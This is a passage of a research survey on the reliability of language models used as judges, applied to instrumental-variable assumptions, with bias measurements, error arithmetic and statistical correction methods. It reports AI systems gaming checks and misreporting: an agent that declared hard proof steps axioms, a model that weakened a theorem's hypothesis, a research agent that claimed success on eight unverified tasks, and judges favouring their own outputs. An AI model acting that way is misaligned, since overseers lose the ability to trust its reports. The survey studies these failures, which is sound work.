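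Contested instruments resemble the ties. A judge that never answers "doubtful" could match economists on 85 percent of the instruments they have a clear view on without identifying any that economists consider doubtful.

### Length and fluency

Estimates of length bias depend heavily on the method. Norman and colleagues compared the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that this bias is now small, at least with the one prompt they used. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger association when they had eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from practicing physicians. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after they controlled for which model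 wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list.

Part of that association may be deserved, because a longer medical answer may be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria that the judges had to score. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment that separated length from content by pairing long clinical answers with unrelated questions. The answers still received high scores. They also cite evidence that judges rate predictable text more highly than people do, which suggests a preference for fluency. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in one of four judge models, Skywork.

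A long defense of an instrument may deserve more weight if it rules out more of the other ways the instrument could affect the outcome. But a language model can write a long, fluent defense of any instrument, so a judge that rewards length would accept more invalid ones. Han had GPT-5 rewrite 6,000 candidate instruments in one format, which reduces differences in length but makes the defenses of bad instruments as polished as those of good ones.

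### Preference for the judge's own output

A judge may rank its own answers highly because they are better. Ansari and colleagues control for this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models wrote and ranked the answers, and the prompt did not reveal which model wrote each answer. For each answer, the bias is the average rank from the other seven judges minus the rank from the model that wrote it. The researchers also computed a similar difference for scores from 0 to 5. The average ranks below are derived from the biases and win rates they report.

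| Judge | Its answers' rank, other judges | Its answers' rank, itself | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
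| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The average rank bias was 1.22 places. The bias of the two Qwen models may be partly noise. A judge that ranked at random would place every answer at 4.5 on average, so answers that other judges rank near 7 would appear to gain more than two places without any self-preference. Noise cannot explain the results for the GPT models, whose answers other judges placed near the middle or above it. Physicians had not finished their own review, so nobody yet knows whether Sol or the other seven judges ranked Sol's answers more accurately.

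The bias was 1.26 places when the judges received no scoring criteria, and it fell by only 0.09 when they could see who had written each answer. The judges seem to respond to style or to a shared idea of a good answer rather than to the author's name. They also ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Combined with the average of 1.22, this implies a bias of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for those of the other model in its family.

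*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of what researchers measure as self-preference comes from uncertainty. A judge that gets a math problem wrong is likely to approve the same wrong answer from any model. When the study controlled for this with models of matched ability, average self-preference fell by 99 percent on MATH500, a set of math problems. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, 7 of 11 models still showed statistically significant self-preference.

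Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied self-preference in 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more so. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) reports self-preference in hiring too, with models preferring résumés they had written to human ones even when the quality of the content was controlled for.

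For an untestable assumption, it hardly matters whether the bias comes from style or a repeated mistake. A model that overlooks a route from instrument to outcome when it proposes the instrument will probably overlook it again when it judges the instrument. *IV Co-Scientist* uses the same model for both tasks. Han used GPT-4o to propose instruments and GPT-5 to judge them, but both come from OpenAI.

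### Citations, reputation and consensus

Deference to authority is harder to isolate, because a good reputation is some evidence of quality. A clean experiment would describe an instrument twice in identical words, add to one version that a leading journal had published it or that most economists accept it, and compare the verdicts. The nearest measurements concern how answers display their sources. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) studies instructions that tell judges to ignore citation display, formatting and polish but still pick the better answer when the answers differ in substantive support. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* warns that judges differ in their preferences, and that checking them only against human preferences can hide these differences. A judge that favors citations might score well on such a check if people favor them too. The sycophancy experiments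 described earlier measured the effect of pressure from a user, which is a different influence.

Some judges are prompted to defer to authority. One criterion in Ansari and colleagues' study is how authoritative an answer's sources are, which makes sense for medical advice. It would be misleading for exclusion, because a citation shows that somebody used an instrument, and researchers who use one nearly always defend it. For example, when the instrument is the death rates of early European settlers, a judge could accept it by deferring to the famous original paper, or reject it by deferring to the published critique, without examining how settler deaths might affect a country's income today.

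### Wording and the overrating of scientific claims

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by presenting 18 research conclusions in three forms. The first was a generic, a flat statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The second used the past tense, and the third added a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 for credibility and for how widely it applied.

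| Group | Credibility of generics, compared with laypeople | Breadth of generics, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| Psychologists | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.69 | +0.53 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +1.05 | +0.25 |

ChatGPT-5 rated the claims almost 1.3 points more credible than biomedical researchers did. Across all groups, hedging lowered credibility by 0.14 points, and the past tense raised it by 0.05. People saw past-tense claims as narrower, but judging by the coefficients, tense hardly changed the models' ratings of breadth. Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a typical significant finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged generic 52 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people.

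The higher ratings may be correct, because the conclusions came from leading journals and a model may know of other studies that support them. The 50 chats with each model are repeated runs of one system, so they provide little evidence about how other models would respond. But the study suggests that agreement with laypeople would be a poor check on a judge of scientific claims, and that these two models differ from the experts more than laypeople do.

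Researchers usually state the exclusion assumption as an unqualified generalization, for example "distance to college affects earnings only through schooling". A judge with ChatGPT-5's tendencies would probably overrate the credibility of such a statement. A simple check is to submit the same assumption as an unqualified claim, a hedged claim and a question, and to distrust any verdict that changes with the wording.

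### Why a judge is lenient in one set-up and harsh in another

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, had five judges grade 30 research plans against checklists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plan defines a certain metric. Two people graded the same plans, and a third settled their disagreements. All five judges were lenient, in that they wrongly answered "yes" more often than they wrongly answered "no". The published accuracy, precision and recall figures imply roughly these error rates:

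| Judge | Unmet criteria marked as met | Met criteria marked as unmet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 28% | 3% |

ARGUS, by contrast, was much harsher than its human annotators. A checklist tests whether something is present, and partial evidence, such as a loosely related passage, can be enough for a "yes". ARGUS instead rates whether the evidence is adequate and treats missing evidence as high risk.

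A simple model separates a judge's ability from its threshold. Suppose a judge gives each claim a score, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1 for sound claims and 0 for unsound ones. If the judge accepts every claim that scores above 0, it accepts 50 percent of the unsound claims and flags 16 percent of the sound ones. If the threshold is 1, it accepts 16 percent of the unsound claims and flags 50 percent of the sound ones. The judge is equally good at telling sound claims from unsound ones in both cases.

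A judge's apparent bias toward its own answers also depends on whether it scores or ranks them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, but ranked them above 94 percent of competing answers. Both can happen when a judge gives every answer a low score, so low scores for its own answers don't rule out a preference for them.

The wording of a prompt about exclusion can therefore push the verdict either way. A model can easily find reasons to say yes when asked whether the instrument is plausible, but a capable model asked for any route from the instrument to earnings that bypasses the treatment will nearly always find one, because almost everything is connected to earnings somehow. A false acceptance rate measured with one prompt does not apply to the other.

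### Why a panel of judges may add little

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges and follow the majority. Suppose each of three judges accepts 30 percent of invalid instruments, and the panel accepts an instrument if at least two of them do. If their errors are independent, the panel's false acceptance rate is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 ≈ 22%

If the judges on a panel are all wrong about the same instruments, the panel's error rate stays at 30 percent. Enlarging the panel to 15 judges would reduce the rate to 5 percent if their errors were independent, but would not change it if their errors were fully shared.

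In practice, judges seem to share some of their errors. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on how chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis. The judges' kappas with the consensus were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. If two judges make independent errors on yes-or-no ratings, the kappa between them should equal the product of their kappas with the consensus, provided that both answers are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions.

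| Pair | Kappa expected with independent errors | Measured kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Gemini | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Kimi and Gemini | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Kimi and Qwen | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Each pair of judges agreed more than independent errors would predict, so they often departed from the human consensus together. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote would have reached a kappa of about 0.85 if the errors had been independent, but it reached 0.74, slightly below Gemini alone. The expected figures are approximate because the real ratings may not have been evenly balanced.

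*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that, on a sample of 50 items, all four of its LLM judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician about whether a model had expressed appropriate uncertainty. Combining judges from different companies made the verdicts more reliable but no more valid. Requiring unanimity looked better than taking a majority vote, though the paper offers this as a hypothesis for a larger study. Requiring unanimity also means rejecting more claims that are sound.

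Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, are more optimistic about panels. They study emotional support, where human raters often disagree, and argue that agreement among judges from different developers can replace a human standard. They found about 15 times as much variation between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, which is a good reason to add a different judge instead of rerunning the same one. But agreement between judges, like agreement between instruments, can come from a shared bias.

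Shared errors are a particular danger with new instruments. Models from different developers are trained on largely the same economics papers, so they are all likely to repeat the published objections to rainfall as an instrument and to miss a route from instrument to outcome that no author has written about. A panel of economists could fail in the same way, because economists read the same papers.

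### Tasks on which judges match people

Strong judges match human consistency on many tasks. In *Judge's Verdict*, a study from Nvidia, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers by comparing each with a supplied correct answer. Three human annotators did the same and agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.80. By the study's standard, 27 models were at least as consistent as the annotators. The standard is fairly loose, because it allows one standard deviation either way and estimates that deviation from only three pairs of people, but several models had kappas above 0.80. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875 against the correctness labels, and GPT-5 made few errors on the *Idea2Plan* checklists.

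In these tasks, the judge can compare a text with an answer key or a list of criteria, or check the answer by working through the problem. Exclusion has no answer key, and analyzing the data cannot supply one. Some parts of the job do resemble these tasks, such as checking whether a paper mentions employers moving to college towns or reports results for people whose schooling did not depend on distance. A strong judge can probably do these parts about as well as a person. But success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preference as the standard, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which uses correctness.

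## How a wrong verdict carries into accepted results

A judge's error rates measure how often it misjudges a single claim, but a researcher works with all the claims it accepted. How many of those are false also depends on how many false claims the judge was given and how many chances each had to be accepted. Nobody has followed real instruments from an LLM judge's verdict to a published estimate, so the figures for instruments below are calculations. Researchers have measured some related steps, such as what happens when a system revises its work on a judge's advice.

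### How many accepted instruments are sound

Suppose a system proposes 100 instruments and 20 of them are valid. The judge accepts 80 percent of the valid ones and 36 percent of the invalid ones, which is the more favorable reading of the *IV Co-Scientist* test (9 of 25). It then passes 16 valid instruments and about 29 invalid ones, so only 36 percent of the accepted instruments are sound. (It is a coincidence that this equals the false acceptance rate.)

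The table shows the sound share for other starting points, assuming throughout that the judge accepts 80 percent of valid instruments. The last column uses the less favorable reading of the same test.

| Valid among candidates | False acceptance 5% | 10% | 36% | 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 36% | 24% |
| 50% | 94% | 89% | 69% | 56% |

The rule behind the table is simpler to state in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an instrument is valid by the ratio of the acceptance rate for valid instruments to the rate for invalid ones, here 0.80/0.36 ≈ 2.2. Odds of 20 to 80 become about 20 to 36. For 90 percent of accepted instruments to be valid, the ratio would have to be 36, which means a false acceptance rate of about 2 percent. To show that a judge's rate is that low, a researcher would need to give it about 135 instruments known to be invalid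 and see it reject every one.

When the ratio is 1, acceptance carries no information. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies this to generative AI by adapting John Ioannidis's argument that most published research findings are false. If AI can make any finding look convincing, a convincing appearance is no longer evidence, and the share of published findings that are true falls to the share of researchers' starting hypotheses that were true.

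Nobody knows what share of the instruments that language models propose are valid. Han's economists gave the most novel candidates an average validity below 2.5 out of 5 in five of six domains, which suggests that the share is low, though a rating is not a probability. The acceptance rate is not much help in finding out. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a formula that, in the terms used here, reads

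share accepted = f + (a − f) × share valid

where a is the judge's acceptance rate for valid items and f is its false acceptance rate. With a = 0.80 and f = 0.36, the judge accepts 45 percent of candidates when 20 percent are valid and 38 percent when only 5 percent are. The candidates have become four times less likely to be valid, and a researcher who watches the acceptance rate would hardly notice.

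The same arithmetic applies to judges that look for something rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check whether the citations in a paper are real. If 2 percent of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags would be false alarms. This estimate combines the assumed 2 percent with error rates measured on a benchmark, and it implies that GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one. A more cautious model caught fewer bad citations but did better because it raised far fewer false alarms.

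### Trying again until something passes

When the judge rejects a candidate, many systems revise it or propose another, then submit again. If each invalid candidate has a 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n passes is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67 percent for five candidates and 89 percent for ten. At the 36 percent rate, five candidates are enough to reach 89 percent.

These figures assume the judge's errors are independent across candidates. If a system kept proposing variants of one idea to a consistent judge, it would get much the same verdict each time, so extra attempts would make little difference. Real systems probably fall between these two cases.

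Repetition does the most damage on questions that have no valid instrument. Suppose a system proposes candidate instruments for 100 research questions. For 50 of the questions, 40 percent of the candidates are valid, and for the other 50, none are. The judge accepts 80 percent of valid candidates and 20 percent of invalid ones.

| | One attempt per question | Up to ten attempts, stopping at the first acceptance |
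|---|---|---|
| Questions with an accepted instrument | 32 | 94 |
| Accepted instruments that are valid | 16 | 36 |
| Share that are valid | 50% | 38% |

With one attempt, the system correctly reports that it found nothing for 40 of the 50 hopeless questions. With ten attempts, it does so for only about five, even though the judge is no worse than before.

A limit on the number of attempts helps only if the system returns nothing when it reaches the limit. Girshovitz and colleagues' causal pipeline allows up to 12 rounds of checking and repair for each analysis script. If no version passes, it outputs the last one. They warn that their final results therefore include both approved and unapproved scripts. A reader who sees only the output could mistake an unapproved script for an approved one.

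Readers often can't tell how many attempts lie behind a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that carry out research with little human direction and examines 24 in detail. The developers of 16 systems disclosed how the reported results were selected, but the developers of only nine released the random seeds or execution logs that would let someone retrace a run.

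### Why the top score is often partly a mistake

When a system ranks many candidates and keeps the best, the winner usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrates it.

Suppose a judge's score is the candidate's true quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 scores will on average be about 3.5 points above the mean. Half of that lead comes from quality and half from error, so the top candidate is expected to be about 1.8 points better than average, and the judge to overrate it by about 1.8 points. With ten candidates, the expected overrating is 1.1 points. Under these assumptions, judging more candidates yields a better winner on average, but the judge also overrates that winner by more.

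A wider search can even lead to worse instruments if the judge's largest errors are all in one direction. Suppose 20 percent of instruments are valid and their scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Invalid instruments average 0 but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5, because some of them have the features that the judge scores highly. Of the instruments that score above 1, 33 percent are valid. Above 3, the share is 20 percent, no better than picking at random, and above 4 it is 8 percent. A researcher who raised the threshold to be careful would therefore select a smaller share of valid instruments.

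Whether real judges behave like this with instruments is unknown, but it is plausible if they reward fluency or a lack of published criticism.

Some research systems build this kind of selection into their design. According to Ding and colleagues, the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine learning papers, runs an automated reviewer over its own drafts to decide which results to keep. CycleResearcher trains the model that writes papers on the scores of a paired reviewer model. Ding and colleagues argue that the writer then learns to produce whatever the reviewer is biased towards, such as confident phrasing. They support this with studies of biased reviewers, but give no measurement of how far the scores diverged from the quality of the papers.

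### Critics that check different things

Two critics provide a double check only if both can catch the same flaw. In *IV Co-Scientist*, only the exclusion critic can reject an instrument that violates only exclusion.

Suppose the exclusion critic and the independence critic each accept 30 percent of the instruments that violate their own condition and 90 percent of those that satisfy it. An instrument that violates both conditions then passes both critics 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time, but one that violates only exclusion passes 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 percent of the time. Suppose also that of 100 candidates, 20 are valid, 50 violate only exclusion, 20 violate only independence and 10 violate both. The critics then accept about 16 valid instruments and 20 invalid ones, so about 45 percent of the accepted instruments are valid. Applying the 9 percent rate to all 80 invalid candidates would wrongly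 give 69 percent. The independence critic still helps, because with the exclusion critic alone the figure would be 33 percent.

An instrument that violates only the exclusion restriction would face only one real check even if these critics' errors were entirely independent, so this problem is separate from shared errors.

A perfect check has the same limitation. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a system that proposes and proves new theorems about methods of causal inference. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, so a faulty proof cannot pass. But Lean does not check whether the theorem is the intended one. In one run, a model changed a hypothesis, and the proof established a weaker result than the paper claimed. In another, an agent declared the hardest steps to be axioms instead of proving them. Tan and Syrgkanis added an automatic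 scan for such axioms and an audit in which language models compare each formal statement with the English claim.

The system also relies on language models to judge whether a theorem is new and interesting. Of 144 recorded runs, it accepted 14, downgraded 59 as correct but not novel enough, and rejected 71. Tan and Syrgkanis acknowledge that no independent human has validated the quality ratings and that they have not estimated how often the audit of statements errs. If the reviewing models wrongly passed 5 percent of the correct but unoriginal results, about three of the 14 accepted results should have been downgraded, though their proofs would still be valid.

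Lean also cannot establish that an assumption holds in a particular study. The system's library includes a verified proof that, if exclusion and the other conditions hold, dividing the earnings gap by the schooling gap gives the average effect for the people whose schooling the instrument changes. But the proof cannot show that distance to college satisfies exclusion, because that depends on facts about colleges and wages.

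### From an invalid instrument to a published number

Once an invalid instrument has been accepted, the harm depends on the bias γ/π, the instrument's direct effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the treatment. In the schooling example, a year of schooling raises earnings by $500, and growing up near a college adds $50 directly. Suppose the study has 160,000 people, half of whom grew up near a college. Schooling has a standard deviation of two years, and the unexplained part of earnings has a standard deviation of $2,000.

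| Extra schooling from a nearby college | Estimate tends to | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 years | $750 | $50 | $652 to $848 | 400 |
| 0.1 years | $1,000 | $100 | $804 to $1,196 | 100 |
| 0.05 years | $1,500 | $200 | $1,108 to $1,892 | 25 |

The direct effect is $50 in every row. It triples the estimate in the last row, and no row's interval contains the true $500. The F-statistic is always above 10, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold for an acceptable instrument, so the instrument would pass a test of relevance in every row.

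The standard error can't reveal the problem, because it measures only how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The standard error in the first row would be the same if exclusion held and schooling were worth $750, as in the earlier example, where the interval is correct. More data makes the problem worse in one respect, because the interval shrinks around the wrong number.

The usual preference for publishing statistically significant results further favors invalid instruments. Suppose that none of the treatments has any effect, and that each invalid instrument has a bias of five standard errors, as in the table. Of the instruments that the judge accepted, about one of the 16 valid ones will give a significant result by chance, and nearly all of the 29 invalid ones will give one because of their bias. If only significant results are published, about 97 percent of the published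 effects will come from invalid instruments, compared with 64 percent of those the judge accepted. This is an extreme case, because valid instruments would also give significant results more often if the treatments worked.

Biased verdicts can also affect published results directly when researchers run statistical tests on the judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that such tests can produce far too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. For most measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was greatest when agreement was high.

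A judge's agreement with experts offers little protection against a small bias. Suppose two prompting strategies produce equally good instruments, but the judge overrates those from one strategy by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 instruments from each strategy, the difference would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level 11 percent of the time. With 2,000 from each, it would be significant 89 percent of the time. A bias that small would barely lower the judge's correlation with experts. The ability to score thousands of items is one of the main attractions of LLM judges, but it also makes a slight bias more likely to produce a significant finding.

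### Analyses that run and still give the wrong answer

Computing an estimate from an accepted instrument also requires code, which language models increasingly write. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, measured how often such code runs without error but gives the wrong result. They built 100 artificial datasets for four research designs, including instrumental variables. Seven models each wrote an analysis from a research question and a preview of the data. A benchmark program computed a reference estimate from the same data.

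Of the 426 analyses that ran, 66 (15.5 percent) failed verification. Of these, 40 gave an estimate too far from the reference and 26 gave no usable estimate. Failure rates differed greatly between models, at 2 percent for Claude Sonnet and 78 percent (35 of 45) for Kimi.

The 15.5 percent failure rate depends on how the estimates are scored. An estimate passes the benchmark if it is within 50 percent of the reference, and with a 10 percent limit the failure rate rises to 27.2 percent. The researchers also changed the scoring three times after collecting most of the outputs, which lowered the rate from 56.1 to 33.1 and then to 15.5 percent. They disclose these changes and report that the ranking of the models stayed the same.

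It was hard to tell from the written answer whether the computed one was right. A keyword search for the direction of the effect matched the true direction in 68 percent of the correct analyses and 60 percent of the incorrect ones. A judge that reads only the text of a report would struggle to tell correct analyses from incorrect ones if it relied on the same kind of evidence, though a language model can read much more closely than a keyword search.

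In a further test, nine models read a description of a real study, chose a research design before seeing any data, and then applied it to an artificial dataset with the same structure. They recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0 percent of cases. When the researchers supplied the reference design and its technical conventions, the models succeeded in 51.5 percent of cases. A good design therefore matters a great deal, but nearly half of the analyses still failed when the models were given one.

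These failures do not include errors from false assumptions, because the reference estimate is calculated as if the research design were valid. If exclusion failed in one of the datasets, a program that correctly divided one gap by the other would get the same biased answer as the benchmark and pass. If the two kinds of error were unrelated and 36 percent of accepted instruments were sound, about 30 percent of accepted instruments would lead to a correct estimate (0.36 × 0.845).

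Girshovitz and colleagues used a system to try to catch both kinds of error before an analysis reaches real data. A reviewer agent first has to approve the study plan, which takes at least two rounds. The system then generates artificial datasets, some of which violate an assumption of the plan, and the analysis code has to recover the known effect and detect the planted violations. They ran each of 33 benchmark cases twice, once with a precise question and once with a vague one, and compared the system with a single script written by Claude Opus 4.6.

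| | Full pipeline | Single script |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, precise questions | 30% | 39% |
| Missing confidence intervals, precise questions | 11 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Missing confidence intervals, vague questions | 13 of 33 | 5 of 33 |
| Effects with the wrong sign, both kinds of question | 0 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Average cost per run | about $12 | about $0.15 |

The single script had the smaller average error on vague questions, so the pipeline did not consistently improve accuracy. Girshovitz and colleagues see its main benefit in how it failed. It sometimes reported that a required instrument was missing, or that the data supported only a descriptive claim, instead of returning a confident estimate. A good judge should do this when an assumption looks doubtful. But some of the missing intervals came from ordinary crashes, and the warnings are also a model's verdicts, which nobody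 checked against the truth.

The artificial datasets also can't test what matters most for exclusion, because with one instrument and linear relationships, no program could detect a violation from the data. Code can pass such a test only if the planted violation is detectable, and passing would then be little evidence about undetectable violations.

### When acting on a verdict adds errors

A judge whose comments guide revisions can create errors as well as let them through. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, using texts that had to satisfy explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, commented on each response, the original model revised it, and a program counted how many requirements the new version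 met.

| What the writer received | Requirements fixed | Requirements broken | Met afterwards (84% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from a judge that saw only the response | 90 | 331 | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 98 | 56 | 87% |

The uninformed judge led the writer to break almost six times as many requirements and did not help it fix more problems. Of the 331 broken requirements, 185 were ones the judge had complained about although the text already met them. The other 146 were side effects of other changes. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the cycle on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85 percent to 73, 71 and then 68 percent over three rounds. Acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the damage by about 60 percent.

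This judge was unusually handicapped because it had not seen what the writer was asked to do. When it saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, its comments still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. On factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 77 to 73 percent after comments from a judge that saw the question but not the source material. It fell to 74 percent when the model was merely told to revise, so the comments themselves did no clear harm there. On arithmetic problems, an instruction to revise without any comments did the most harm, cutting the share of correct solutions from 88 to 69 percent, apparently because the models treated it as a sign that something was wrong.

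Judges that saw the relevant material did better, but not always by much. With that material, Gemini's comments raised the share of requirements met to 88 percent, barely above the share reached by revising without comments. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same material, improved the results on all three tasks.

None of these tasks involved causal assumptions, but a judge of exclusion also lacks the decisive fact, which is the size of the direct effect. It does see the instrument and the research question, so it is closer to the judge that lacked only the source material. Repeated criticism could still lead a system to drop a valid instrument. If the system then accepts another from the pool of candidates described at the start, the replacement has only a 36 percent chance of being valid. Kumar and colleagues could count the damage because a program checked which requirements were met. A causal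 pipeline has no such program for exclusion, so its developers would see only that the critic no longer reported a problem.

### How common self-judging loops are

In the best available count, Ding and colleagues found that nine of the 24 research systems they coded feed their own results back into the next step. They classify such a loop as externally validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement, determines the next step. Only CAMEO, a 2020 materials-discovery platform that does not use a language model, meets this standard. In seven others, the next step depends on an internal measure, which may be a benchmark score, a test of whether the task succeeded or an automated reviewer. For the remaining system, the developers claim a closed loop, but the released material does not show how it works.

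None of the language-model systems in the sample has an externally validated loop, but this doesn't show that they all rely on an LLM judge, because the survey's count puts scores on held-out data in the same category as a model's opinion. A held-out score is a much firmer check. Ding and colleagues also write that most systems that go from idea to finished paper rely on a model's own judgment for feedback, without giving a number. The classification is uncertain too. A second person coded ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first coder on the level of autonomy for only five.

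The survey mainly covers machine learning research, where a system can run an experiment and look at the score. It cites an audit in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the results passed verification. The auditors could discover this because each task had an outcome to check. A system that searched for instruments and approved them itself could also wrongly report that they satisfy exclusion, and an auditor would have no outcome to check the report against.

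## What statistical correction and sensitivity analysis can guarantee

A researcher who cannot audit every verdict can ask experts to label a sample of the claims, then use the labels to correct the judge's overall results. Sensitivity analysis computes how much a conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong by a stated amount. Both methods have mathematical guarantees, but neither can establish that a particular assumption is true.

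### Correcting an acceptance rate with expert labels

Suppose a judge accepts 60 percent of 1,000 claims. Experts then label another 100 claims, drawn at random from the same source. The judge accepts 60 of these and the experts accept 45, so by the experts' standard the judge's rate is 15 points too high. Subtracting the excess gives a corrected rate of 60 − 15 = 45 percent. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference:

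corrected rate = judge's rate on unlabeled claims + (experts' rate − judge's rate on labeled claims)

If the judge had accepted 70 percent of the 1,000 claims, the corrected rate would be 55 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the correction is unbiased for yes-or-no verdicts at any sample size if both sets of claims are independent samples of the same kind.

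The correction changes the average acceptance rate but not the individual verdicts. Suppose the experts reject 20 of the 60 labeled claims that the judge accepts. Then they would probably reject about 200 of the 600 claims that the judge accepted in the larger set, but the method cannot show which 200. The corrected rate also estimates how many claims the experts would accept, which may differ from how many are true.

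Comparing two groups requires expert labels from both, because the judge's bias may differ between them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 85 percent agreement can overestimate or underestimate a rate by up to 15 points. Such a judge could therefore rank two groups wrongly even if their true rates differed by almost 30 points. To correct Han's comparison of prompting strategies this way, economists would have to score some candidates from every strategy.

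### How many expert labels a judge can save

The 100 expert labels alone give an estimate of 45 percent, with a standard error of 5.0 points. The judge is worth adding only if it makes the estimate more precise, and in this example the simple correction does not. Its standard error is also 5.0 points, because the difference between the judge's verdict and the experts' verdict varies almost as much from claim to claim as the experts' verdict does.

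A better version gives the judge a weight λ. Let Y be the expert's verdict on a claim and f the judge's, each 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The estimate is then

average Y on labeled claims + λ × (average f on unlabeled claims − average f on labeled claims)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If there are so many unlabeled claims that their average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate with n expert labels is

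(σ_Y² − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ²σ_f²) / n

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/σ_f², where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Without the judge, the variance is σ_Y²/n, so using the judge multiplies the effective number of expert labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ is 0.53, so the 100 expert labels are equivalent to at most 140. With only 1,000 unlabeled claims, they are equivalent to 135, and the standard error falls from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

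| Correlation between judge and experts | What 100 expert labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.64 | 169 |
| 0.90 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

The first two rows use correlations from earlier sections: the highest that Bao and colleagues found for general-purpose judges of hypotheses, and the one Han found for instrument validity. These rows are only a guide because Han's figure is a rank correlation.

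A better formula would not help much. For yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method using the same information can beat 1/(1 − ρ²). *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) adds that when the judge gives scores on a scale, the weighted correction may fall short of the best possible one, which first replaces each score with the average expert verdict for claims with that score.

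Dorner and colleagues mainly studied judges that grade other language models. They proved that if the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the graded model is right, it can at most double the value of the labels. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the maximum gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The same mathematics applies to instruments. If experts reject 80 percent of the candidates, a program that always answers "invalid" agrees with them 80 percent of the time, and a judge that agrees no more often than that cannot more than double the value of their labels.

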